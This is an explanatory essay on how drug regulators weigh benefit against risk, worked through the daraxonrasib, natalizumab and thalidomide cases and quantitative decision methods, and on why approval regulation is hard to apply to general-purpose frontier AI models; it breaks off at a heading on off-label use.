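# Weighing benefit against risk in approval decisions, from drugs to general-purpose AI

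## What does it mean to approve a product on a balance of benefit and risk?

Under approval regulation, a company must test a product, and a regulator must then clear it, before anyone may sell or use it. Medicines are the best-known case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs may go on sale in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency and dozens of other bodies do the same elsewhere. The decision rests on a benefit-risk balance, a judgement that a product's benefits in a stated use outweigh its harms.

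Some people want to treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models the same way. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale. Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the debate since then had relied mostly on vague metaphors, and they tried to define what such a regime consists of.

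In their answer, the regulator makes the firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as a launch. Many familiar kinds of regulation have only one of these two parts. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the argument, pointed out that the FDA inspects food makers, but most foods don't need its permission before they go on sale. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, made some developers report test results to the government but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them.

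Testing and the regulator's power to veto also strengthen each other. A firm that needs permission will run its trials the way the regulator wants, and because regulators usually set a higher standard than the firm would, it will test more than it otherwise would. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments and very little from the decision. The method is also used outside medicine, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists the US aviation and nuclear regulators alongside the FDA as possible models for AI.

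### How a drug gets approved

On 26 August 2026, the FDA approved daraxonrasib (Rasonque), a daily tablet for pancreatic cancer (HMP Global Learning Network, 2026). It blocks RAS, a protein that drives the growth of most pancreatic tumours. The case is a useful example because both the benefit and the side effects were substantial.

Every drug starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before testing it on people, the maker must apply for permission and submit the study plan, the animal data and an ethics board's approval, according to *Premarket assessment*, a guide to the FDA by the AI Now Institute, which researches the technology industry. Human trials then begin with Phase I, which tests mainly for toxicity. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in growing numbers of people who have the disease.

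A trial needs an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, which FDA staff and the drug's maker agree on. Sometimes they accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, because the outcome that patients care about takes too long to observe. The Rasonque investigators measured how long patients lived, and how long they lived before the cancer progressed, so they didn't need a surrogate. The trial also needed a comparator, which is what the drug has to beat. The comparator was chemotherapy, and each doctor chose among four standard regimens.

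The investigators randomly assigned 248 patients to the tablet and 252 to chemotherapy. In the drug's label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), its maker, Revolution Medicines, reports median survival of 13.2 months on Rasonque and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. Thirty per cent of patients on the drug had serious adverse reactions, and 87% had a rash, which was severe in 13%. Severe fatigue and severe anaemia were twice as common on chemotherapy. In the company's pooled data from this trial and an earlier one, 0.9% of the 425 patients on the drug had a perforated gut and 2.4% had inflammation of the lungs, and each condition killed one person.

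Once the maker has its results, it files a new drug application. FDA reviewers then assess whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug to a consistent quality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A review usually takes 10 to 12 months. According to the American Cancer Society's *Daraxonrasib Shows Promise as a Treatment for Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), the FDA accepted the Rasonque application on 22 July 2026 and approved the drug five weeks later under a pilot scheme for national health priorities. The approval rested mainly on one randomised trial. That has been normal only since February 2026, when two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary,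 2026) that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would ordinarily replace the customary two trials.

The FDA approved Rasonque for an indication, meaning a particular disease, group of patients and use. The indication covers adults with metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma (the most common pancreatic cancer, once it has spread) who have already had at least one drug treatment that acts on the whole body, or who cannot take such treatments in combination. The randomised trial enrolled only people who had already had one treatment, so even in this clear case the FDA extrapolated a little by including people who cannot take combinations.

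The FDA can do more than approve or veto a product. In May, three months before approving the drug, the agency let the company supply it to patients outside its trials. The agency can also attach conditions to an approval, such as further studies or limits on distribution, and can later change the label or take the product off the market.

### Why "safe" means safe enough

Since 1938, US law has required makers to prove a drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to prove it is effective. To meet this efficacy requirement, they need "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works for the use they propose. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, restated this standard in a dispute between the FDA and the drug company Vanda.

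A drug can be legally "safe" even if it is poisonous, as chemotherapy is. The Supreme Court explained why in *United States v. Rutherford*, a case about Laetrile, a compound related to one found in fruit kernels. Cancer patients wanted Laetrile, but no adequate study supported it. A lower court had sided with the patients, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" have no sensible meaning for people who will die of their disease whatever anyone does. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Marshall (1979) wrote that few if any drugs are safe for everyone in all circumstances, so the FDA usually calls a drug safe if its expected benefit "justifies the risk entailed by its use".

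On that reading, safety includes benefit, so a regulator who knew everything about a drug's side effects and nothing about its benefits could not say whether it was safe. It also follows that a drug that causes no direct harm can still be dangerous. Marshall had in mind the patient who chooses such a drug over a treatment that works, and finds out too late that it does nothing.

The same side effects can therefore be acceptable for one use but not another. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains that, for a deadly disease with no other treatment, reviewers may accept risks they would reject for a condition that is not life-threatening. A hay fever tablet with Rasonque's figures would be very unlikely to win approval.

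### Why an AI model is a different kind of product

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one stated use. The same model may draft a letter to a landlord, find a fault in a computer program and explain a blood test. General-purpose models at or near the top of the field are called frontier models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) repeats a common definition, that they match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

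Catastrophic tail risk is a small probability of very large harm, such as a one in 100,000 chance that a general-purpose AI model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. Third-party harm is harm to people who neither use a product nor agreed to its use. If a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients are third parties.

A new product's marginal benefit and marginal risk are the good and harm it adds to what is already possible without it. Researchers measure a drug's marginal benefit against a comparator, such as an existing treatment. Patients on Rasonque had a median survival of 13.2 months, about six and a half months longer than patients on chemotherapy. The same comparison applies to risk. If existing AI models already give a would-be poisoner as much help as a new model would, the new model adds no risk of poisoning,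 even if its answers look alarming by themselves.

Put side by side, the cancer drug and the frontier model differ on nearly everything the FDA relies on when it weighs.

| | Cancer drug (Rasonque) | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | One disease, at a set stage of treatment | None in particular; users choose, and keep finding new uses |
| Who benefits | The patients who take it | Users, their employers and customers, and people further off, such as patients helped by research done with the model |
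| Who is harmed | Mostly the same patients, after a doctor has warned them; possibly an unborn child | Users, but also strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic |
| How often harm occurs | Often enough to count: serious reactions in 30% of patients, two deaths among 425 from the two rare harms | Small harms are common; the worst imaginable ones have not happened, so there is no rate to observe |
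| Withdrawal | The FDA can take it off the market | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers; nobody can recall a model that others have copied |

The row on who is harmed matters more than it may seem. A cancer patient who takes Rasonque bears the risk and gets the benefit, so the FDA can ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk for such patients. With a frontier model, the benefit may go to an office worker in one country and the harm to a stranger in another. Weighing one person's benefit against another's harm is a different kind of judgement, closer to deciding where to put a chemical plant than to prescribing a drug.

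Carpenter and Ezell examine the mismatch from the regulator's side by asking what approval regulation needs in order to work. Drug regulators can identify the product. Every tablet contains the same molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients add up to evidence about one thing. An AI model is harder to identify because customers can modify it after the regulator has finished testing. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or wrap it in software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and either change can alter its risks. It can then be unclear which version the regulator approved. Developers add to the problem by updating models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses regulating the firm instead of the model.

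The probabilities of harm are also harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. Toxicologists have studied drug damage to the liver for decades, and they know what it looks like, how to measure it and what tends to follow. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. When people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI may be worse than that, because some of the possible events may not have occurred to anyone. They cite the financial stress tests before the crash of 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world is no reason to adopt the strictest rule available.

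Harm from AI may also spread from where it starts, including across borders. A strict regulator in one country would then only partly protect its own citizens, and common international rules would matter more than they do for medicines.

Finally, an AI product may involve several companies. One trains a model, another adapts it, and a third sells a service built on it. The third may make decisions that affect safety while knowing the least about the model. Doctors and insurers police how people use drugs after approval, but AI has few equivalents. Approval at the point of sale may also come too late for AI, because a model can be stolen before its release, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf hurts nobody. But frontier developers are few and easier to spot, because training a frontier model has taken huge computing power and a great deal of money.

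The objections about scattered actors and how easily AI crosses borders concern enforcement, which is a problem for any kind of AI regulation. The changing product and the missing probabilities make the weighing itself difficult, because the FDA's method starts from a known product in a known use and compares rates of good and bad outcomes.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet but could emerge. Drug regulation had a similar start. Under a 1906 law, the US government could act against most bad medicines only after they were on sale, and the modern system developed over decades, alongside advances in statistics and trial design. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, because learning from mistakes is a poor plan if an early mistake could be catastrophic.

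The United States has no such regime today. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models that cannot block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported. A month later, a departing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell, like many people who invoke the FDA, write almost entirely about risk, but benefit is half of what the FDA assesses in a drug. Even if the politics changed, a regulator would still need a way to weigh benefit against risk for a product with countless uses, whose worst harms are rare, vast and borne by outsiders. Should the maker of an AI model also have to prove, as a drug maker must, that its product does what the company claims?

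## How does a drug regulator weigh benefit against risk?

Before approving a drug that has been proved to work, the FDA must still decide whether the benefit is worth the harm, and it has no formula for this. In 2012 Congress told the agency to adopt a structured way of making that decision but did not change the legal test for approval. The agency now uses a table, which it explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), its final guidance to drug makers.

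### The FDA's table

The table's four rows cover the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risk together with its management. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then write an overall conclusion that draws on all four rows.

In the row on the condition, reviewers describe who has the disease, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to patients. The row on current treatments covers how well the existing options work, how safe they are and which patients they fail. These options include non-drug treatments and off-label use, which means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not assessed. Both rows describe the situation without the new drug, and they largely determine how much risk is tolerable. The FDA is likely to accept less risk where safer treatments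 exist, or where healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease.

Reviewers start the benefit row with the trial results. They record how large the effect was, how precisely the trial measured it, how long it lasted, and whether the endpoint matters to patients. They also look at how the benefit varied among patients, because a modest average can conceal a few who did very well. And they ask whether the result will hold for people older or sicker than those in the trial.

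For each important harm, reviewers record how severe and frequent it was, whether it was reversible, and how sure they are that the drug caused it. They also consider whether doctors can predict the harm, catch it early or prevent it. The FDA assesses risk management together with these harms because it judges the drug as doctors would use it, with precautions in place. The precautions range from a warning on the label to a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that can restrict who prescribes or receives the drug.

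Some uncertainty always remains, especially about rare harms and long-term effects. The FDA accepts more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and it may accept smaller trials when a disease is rare. It still requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

The FDA can approve a drug despite a serious risk. The company may find a lower dose that keeps most of the benefit, or the FDA may approve the drug only for patients whose balance of benefit and risk is better. Approval is also easier to justify if patients can tell early whether the drug is working. Patients who get no relief from a painkiller can stop taking it and avoid further risk, but someone taking a drug to prevent a stroke can't tell whether it is working.

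The FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks across the whole population it is intended for. It can therefore refuse a drug that some patients would want, if it expects the drug to do more harm than good overall and nobody can identify in advance which patients would benefit. The agency encourages companies to study which trade-offs patients would accept. These studies can change how much weight reviewers give to a benefit, but they can't replace proof that the benefit exists.

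Most of the people the FDA considers are patients, but not all. With vaccines, reviewers consider the spread of disease to others, and with opioids and other controlled substances they consider misuse by people who were never prescribed them. European law likewise defines the risks of a medicine as risks to patients' health or to public health, in a directive that Andreas Kouroumalis of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) quotes in his lecture *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* (2019).

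### The natalizumab case

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Many patients have relapses, which are bouts of new or worse symptoms, and many become more disabled over the years. Natalizumab (Tysabri), an antibody infused every four weeks, keeps certain white blood cells out of the brain. The FDA granted it accelerated approval, a form of conditional approval, in November 2004. Early results from the main trial, which was designed to last two years, showed a 66% fall in relapses, according to Relias Media's *Natalizumab Receives Accelerated FDA Approval For MS*.

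Three months later the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew natalizumab. Three people in the drug's trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral infection of the brain that usually kills or severely disables, and two of them had died. The FDA also halted the trials, according to its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*.

Researchers then re-examined the people who had taken natalizumab in trials for additional infections and found none, which put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The drug's makers funded that work, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *Anti-inflammatory drug's potentially deadly side effect found to be rare* (2006). The estimate was rough because it rested on three cases. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors in the Middle East and North Africa, gives a 95%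 confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 among patients who had received about 18 monthly doses on average.

Meanwhile the main trial had finished. *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006) reported two-year results for 627 patients randomly assigned to natalizumab and 315 to a placebo. Disability had worsened, and stayed worse, in 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on placebo.

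The EMA would set out such results in what it calls an effects table. Each row is one important good or bad effect, and the columns give its size with the drug and with the comparator, and the main uncertainties. The table below is a simplified version with natalizumab's trial results.

| Effect | Natalizumab | Placebo | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Favourable* | | | |
| Lasting increase in disability within two years | 17% | 29% | True reduction in risk probably between 23% and 57% |
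| Relapses in the first year | 68% fewer than on placebo | | Little doubt that the drug works; longer-term effect less certain |
| *Unfavourable* | | | |
| PML | About 0.1% in all trials | 0% | Only three cases; true rate could be 0.02% or 0.28%; risk after longer use unknown |
| Allergic reaction | 9% | 4% | Serious hypersensitivity reactions in 1% on the drug |
| Fatigue | 27% | 21% | Difference only just statistically significant |

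European assessments used to explain far less. In *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (2017), Kouroumalis showed the agency's 1995 opinion on docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug. In that opinion, the committee agreed that the application contained enough clinical data to support safety and efficacy. The EMA began work on better methods in 2009. Its *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) describes a pilot of the effects table on new medicines in late 2013, and the table later became standard practice. In the EMA's experience, assessors tended to include too much, count the same effect twice, or list effects that had not driven the decision.

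The FDA's table includes the reviewers' reasoning, so a reader can follow the argument from the disease to the decision. The EMA's table puts the numbers side by side, and the argument appears in the accompanying text. Neither table provides a way to measure an infection and a relapse in the same units.

### How many patients for one infection?

The simplest way to compare benefit and risk is to count patients. The number needed to treat is how many people must take a drug for one additional person to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference in the rate of the good outcome with and without the drug. For natalizumab the difference is 29% minus 17%, or 0.12, so the number needed to treat is a little over eight. Doctors would have to treat eight or nine patients for two years to spare one of them a lasting increase in disability.

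The number needed to harm works the same way for a bad outcome. With one extra case of PML, a brain infection, per 1,000 patients, it is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. Dividing this by the number needed to treat, 8.3, gives about 120. If 1,000 patients took natalizumab for two years, about 120 fewer would have a lasting increase in disability, and one would get PML.

The ratio shows where the drug would stop being worthwhile. Someone who cared only about these two outcomes should favour natalizumab if one infection is less bad than 120 cases of worsening disability. But the ratio doesn't measure how bad an infection is. A patient whose disability worsens may walk less well, while a patient with PML will probably die or be severely disabled.

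The figure is also much less exact than it looks. The ratio ranges from 43 to 600 across the confidence interval for the infection rate. The two rates also come from different groups of patients. The disability figures come from patients who took natalizumab alone for two years, whereas the infection rate covers all the trials, including some in which patients also took other drugs. One of the three infected patients had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, rather than multiple sclerosis.

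The measured benefit also depends on what the drug is compared with. In a second large trial, everyone took interferon beta-1a, an established treatment, and half also received natalizumab. *Natalizumab plus interferon beta-1a for relapsing multiple sclerosis* put the probability of worsening disability at 23% with both drugs and 29% with interferon alone. The difference is six percentage points instead of twelve, so the ratio would fall to 60 for the same risk of infection.

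The risk of infection also rises the longer a patient takes natalizumab, particularly after two years, and few people had taken it that long by 2006. In 2009 Practical Neurology reported a Biogen executive's estimate of 1.2 per 10,000, which was probably low because many patients had started recently. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015 and an overall risk of 3.96 per 1,000. Setting that rate against the trial's two-year benefit would bring the ratio down to about 30. This comparison leaves out any benefit after two years. People who took the drug for longer presumably benefited for longer, but nobody had run a placebo group for that long.

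Patients also differ widely from the average. PML is caused by the JC virus, which many people carry without symptoms, and a blood test can detect antibodies to it. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* estimated the risk using data from 36 European hospitals on 1,307 patients, 35 of whom developed PML. The estimates ranged from below 1 in 3,300 for patients with low antibody levels and frequent relapses to 1 in 50 for those with high levels and few relapses. If everyone gained as much as the average trial patient, the ratio would be around 400 for the lowest-risk group and six for the highest-risk group. The second ratio may be even lower, because people with few relapses probably have less to gain.

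### The decision in 2006

The FDA had none of this later evidence when it considered the question in March 2006. Its staff wrote beforehand that they could not tell which patients would have an acceptable balance of benefit and risk, because nobody had measured the infection risk well. The 12 outside advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, but five opposed its use as a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri*.

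On 5 June the FDA allowed sales of natalizumab to resume with a narrower indication. The drug was now for patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them, and they were to take it as their only treatment for the disease. The agency accepted that more patients would die because of the drug, as FDAnews (2006) reported.

Natalizumab came back under a restricted release programme called TOUCH, whose rules the FDA describes in its *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan*. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, and only registered centres could infuse it. Patients had to enrol and sign a form saying they understood the risk of PML. Before every infusion, staff used a checklist to look for new symptoms. Doctors examined patients after three months, after six months and then twice a year. From the six-month visit on, they had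 to decide each time whether treatment should continue. The company had to report any confirmed infection to the FDA within 15 days.

These measures could not prevent the infection, which had no known cure, but they could help doctors notice it early and stop the infusions. They also meant that the company would count infections, which ordinary sales would not have guaranteed. The FDA changed the decision it faced by restricting the drug to people who had run out of good options, which made the alternative to the drug worse and its benefit larger. The registry was expected to reduce the uncertainty about the risk.

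### Turning outcomes into a score

Counting patients handles one benefit and one harm at a time. Multi-criteria decision analysis handles many, by giving each outcome a weight. The analysts first list the outcomes that matter. They convert the results on each one to a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and then ask patients or experts how much it matters to move from one end of each scale to the other. The score of a treatment is

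V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the treatment's value on an outcome and w is the weight of that outcome. The option with the highest total wins. The analysts then change the weights and the data to see whether the winner changes.

IMI PROTECT, a European research consortium, tried this on natalizumab in *MCDA (Deterministic)*, using weights from patient representatives. *Effective communication in benefit-risk assessment* (Nonato, Suzumura and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version of the results. The weights add up to 100, and the outcomes missing from this table did not affect the score.

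| Outcome | Natalizumab compared with placebo, per 1,000 patients | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses | 993 fewer | 8 | +3.97 |
| Lasting increase in disability | 117 fewer | 5 | +0.59 |
| Infusion reactions | 236 more | 3 | −0.71 |
| Convenience | Less convenient | 1 | −0.30 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 10 more | 11 | −0.11 |
| PML | 1.51 more | 54 | −0.08 |
| **Total** | | | **+3.36** |

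The brain infection carries more than half of the total weight but barely affects the result. Its scale runs from no patients infected to every patient infected, and natalizumab moves only 0.15% of the way along it, for a penalty of 0.08 (0.00151 × 54). Infusion reactions are far milder but so common that their penalty is nearly nine times as large, at 0.71. That penalty depends on which placebo rate is used. The weighted table has no infusion reactions on placebo, while Nonato and colleagues' unweighted table has 180 per 1,000, which would reduce the penalty to 0.17.

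The weights also imply how bad each outcome is relative to the others. The relapse scale runs from zero to two relapses, so one relapse is worth 4 points. One PML infection is worth 54, so the patient representatives in effect treated it as no worse than 13 or 14 relapses, or 11 cases of worsening disability. Many people would consider a usually fatal or disabling infection much worse than that. With these weights, one patient in 16 could get the infection before the drug's total fell to zero, and it's hard to imagine a regulator keeping such a drug on sale.

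IMI PROTECT calculated that justifying the 2005 withdrawal, given the disability natalizumab prevented, would have required giving the infection about six times the weight that patients gave it. The drug's benefits still outweighed its risks even with twice as many infections. In *PrOACT-URL Framework*, the consortium concluded that regulators should have approved the drug and kept it on the market. But the withdrawal is weak evidence of how anyone valued an infection, because in February 2005 nobody knew whether there were three cases or thirty, and a pause made sense while doctors looked for more.

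Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, recommend that regulators everywhere adopt the method because it forces experts to state their trade-offs openly and shows which disagreements matter. They describe the FDA's first use of it, on ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots. A trial had tested the drug in people with diabetes and heart disease, and the FDA had to decide whether fewer heart attacks and strokes justified more bleeding. Its experts weighted six outcomes and found the balance favourable for patients at high risk of a heart attack or stroke. The agency then approved the drug for those patients.

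Still, in guidance published the year after Chisholm and colleagues' paper, the FDA calls benefit-risk assessment "a qualitative, subjective judgment" and says that extra calculations may inform the decision but do not determine it. The natalizumab score helps explain why, because it depended heavily on the weights, which are opinions about what matters and differ from one patient to the next. By the patient representatives' weights, one infection is as bad as 11 cases of worsening disability. On those two outcomes alone, natalizumab would be worthwhile for the average trial patient, with a ratio of 120, but not for the patients at greatest risk, with a ratio of six.

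Scores also handle time badly. In *What are the key messages?*, IMI PROTECT notes that its methods fixed a single period for benefits and risks, but a patient may accept a higher chance of dying in a few years in exchange for relief from symptoms now. Scores can also rank only the options that analysts include. The best option in 2006 was one that the FDA and the company designed in response to the evidence, with a new indication and a registry. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* found in 2026 that experts still disagree about which method is best and that drug companies make limited use of any of them.

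### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can err by approving a drug whose harms outweigh its benefits or by refusing one whose benefits outweigh its harms. Stricter standards reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful refusals, unless the regulator also demands more evidence, which takes time and keeps good drugs from patients while it is gathered.

If the regulator had to decide today, it could minimise the expected loss by approving the product when

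p × R > (1 − p) × A

Here p is the probability that benefits outweigh harms, R is the loss from a wrongful refusal, and A is the loss from a wrongful approval. After rearranging, the rule is to approve if p is greater than A ÷ (A + R). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 in 2. It falls to 1 in 11 if a wrongful refusal would be ten times as bad as a wrongful approval, and rises to 10 in 11 if the reverse is true.

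US drug law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness whatever the disease, so a drug with a 1 in 11 chance of working fails, even for people who have nothing else to try. Trials also use similar statistical standards across diseases. They conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck (the Type I error rate), and typically aim for at least an 80% chance that an effective drug will pass.

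Should one error rate serve for every disease? Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the rate would be if regulators set it to minimise expected harm to patients. They assumed that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, with equal probability. Their expected loss is

½ × (N × c₁ × α + n × c₁) + ½ × (N × c₂ × β + γ × n × N × c₂)

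The first bracket applies to a worthless drug. N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm that side effects do to each person, and α is the chance that the drug passes its trial. The n patients who receive it in the trial suffer the side effects whatever the result. The second bracket applies to a drug that works, where β is the chance that it fails the trial and c₂ is the loss to each patient who goes without it. A bigger trial makes both errors rarer but delays the drug for everyone, and the last term measures the harm from that delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4% as much harm as refusing the drug would.

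They estimated the losses from US data on deaths and disability. For every drug, they set c₁ to 0.07, the average harm from medical treatment on a scale where death is 1. They set c₂ to the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimized the expected loss.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a worthless drug | Patients per trial group |
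|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this calculation, the usual 2.5% error rate is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for milder ones. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives best error rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 paper also worked backwards from a standard trial, with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug, and found that it would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

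An error rate of 27.9% means that 27.9% of worthless candidates would be approved. In the model, half of the candidates work and nearly 99% of those pass, so about 22% of approved drugs would be worthless. That share depends heavily on what companies submit. If an easier test attracted weaker candidates and only one in five worked, more than half of the drugs approved with the same pass mark would be worthless, and the best pass mark would be stricter.

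The model probably exaggerates the case for leniency in deadly diseases. It assumes that patients refused a working drug suffer the full severity of their disease, as if the drug would have cured them. Yet it also assumes that a working drug improves whatever the trial measures by only an eighth of a standard deviation. Its single figure for side effects understates the harm of cancer drugs, which tend to be more toxic than most. Natalizumab wouldn't fit the model at all, because it worked and also killed people. The model's numbers are less believable than its general conclusion that the worse the disease, the more wrongful approvals a regulator should be willing to risk to avoid wrongful refusals.

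The FDA tends to accept weaker evidence for serious diseases, usually by allowing surrogate endpoints, smaller trials or less follow-up. It tends not to change the Type I error rate, which is the chance that a trial of an ineffective drug appears to succeed. In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which statisticians combine new results with earlier evidence. Such trials would make it easier to vary the standard of proof by disease. Yet the first method the FDA proposed for designing them was to calibrate to the traditional Type I error rate, as a disappointed commentator noted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

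### The dispute over the 1962 rules

Wrongful approvals attract more attention than wrongful refusals. Doctors could identify and report the patients who developed PML from natalizumab, but nobody could identify the patients who became more disabled because the drug was off the market for 16 months. An official who fears public blame therefore has a reason to be too strict, and in the 1970s some economists argued that the whole American system had become too strict.

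In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure what the efficacy requirement, introduced by a 1962 law, had cost consumers. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, but an average of 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman tried to estimate the value of the missing drugs from what buyers had been willing to pay for new ones, and compared that loss with the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He concluded that the law had cost consumers much more than it had saved them.

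Critics of the FDA called the slowdown the "drug lag". By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

The study got an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts, according to the political scientist David Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. The libertarian magazine *Reason* had predicted that the FDA would attack Peltzman's premises instead of his arithmetic, especially the idea that consumers can judge whether a drug works. Much of his argument depends on that premise. Congress had passed the efficacy requirement because it doubted that doctors and patients could tell good drugs from useless ones without controlled trials. If they couldn't,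 what they paid for a drug before 1962 is a poor guide to what it was worth, and patients lost nothing by going without some of the missing drugs.

A fall in the number of new drugs could have other causes. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations, so other economists compared the United States with Britain, whose companies had access to the same science but worked under different rules.

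*Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits by improving health and helping the economy recover. But the vaccines' makers still had to show that they worked, in randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time by running steps in parallel and by manufacturing doses before the results were in. The case therefore supports faster testing and review more than it supports dropping the proof of efficacy that Peltzman had questioned.

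## What takes the place of an indication when a product has no single use?

An indication settles most of the other choices in the weighing. Once the FDA knows the disease and the patient group, it knows whom the trial must enrol, which outcome counts as success, what the drug has to beat and roughly how much harm is tolerable. Thalidomide shows how much the result of the weighing can depend on the indication. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in dozens of countries gave this sedative to pregnant women for nausea, and it caused thousands of birth defects. In 2006 the FDA approved it, in combination with the steroid dexamethasone, for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

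| | Nausea in pregnancy | Multiple myeloma |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Pregnant women, mostly healthy | Mostly older people with a cancer that is rarely curable |
| Endpoint | Less nausea and vomiting | Response of the cancer to treatment, or longer survival |
| Comparator | A placebo, for a condition that usually passes by itself | Dexamethasone alone |
| Tolerable risk | Almost none, to mother or child | Serious side effects, if patients avoid pregnancy |

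Rajkumar and colleagues reported in 2006 that, in a trial of 207 myeloma patients, the cancer responded in 63% of those taking thalidomide with dexamethasone and 41% of those taking dexamethasone alone. Dangerous blood clots in the veins were also more common with the combination, at 17% against 3%. No regulator would accept a nausea remedy that gave one woman in six such a clot, even if it never harmed a fetus. Thalidomide is just as dangerous to a fetus when taken for myeloma, so the FDA allowed only registered doctors and pharmacies to supply it and required repeated pregnancy tests for women who could conceive.

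Without an indication, nobody could say whether thalidomide's benefits outweigh its risks. A regulator has the same problem with a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't specify a disease, population or endpoint.

### Off-label use

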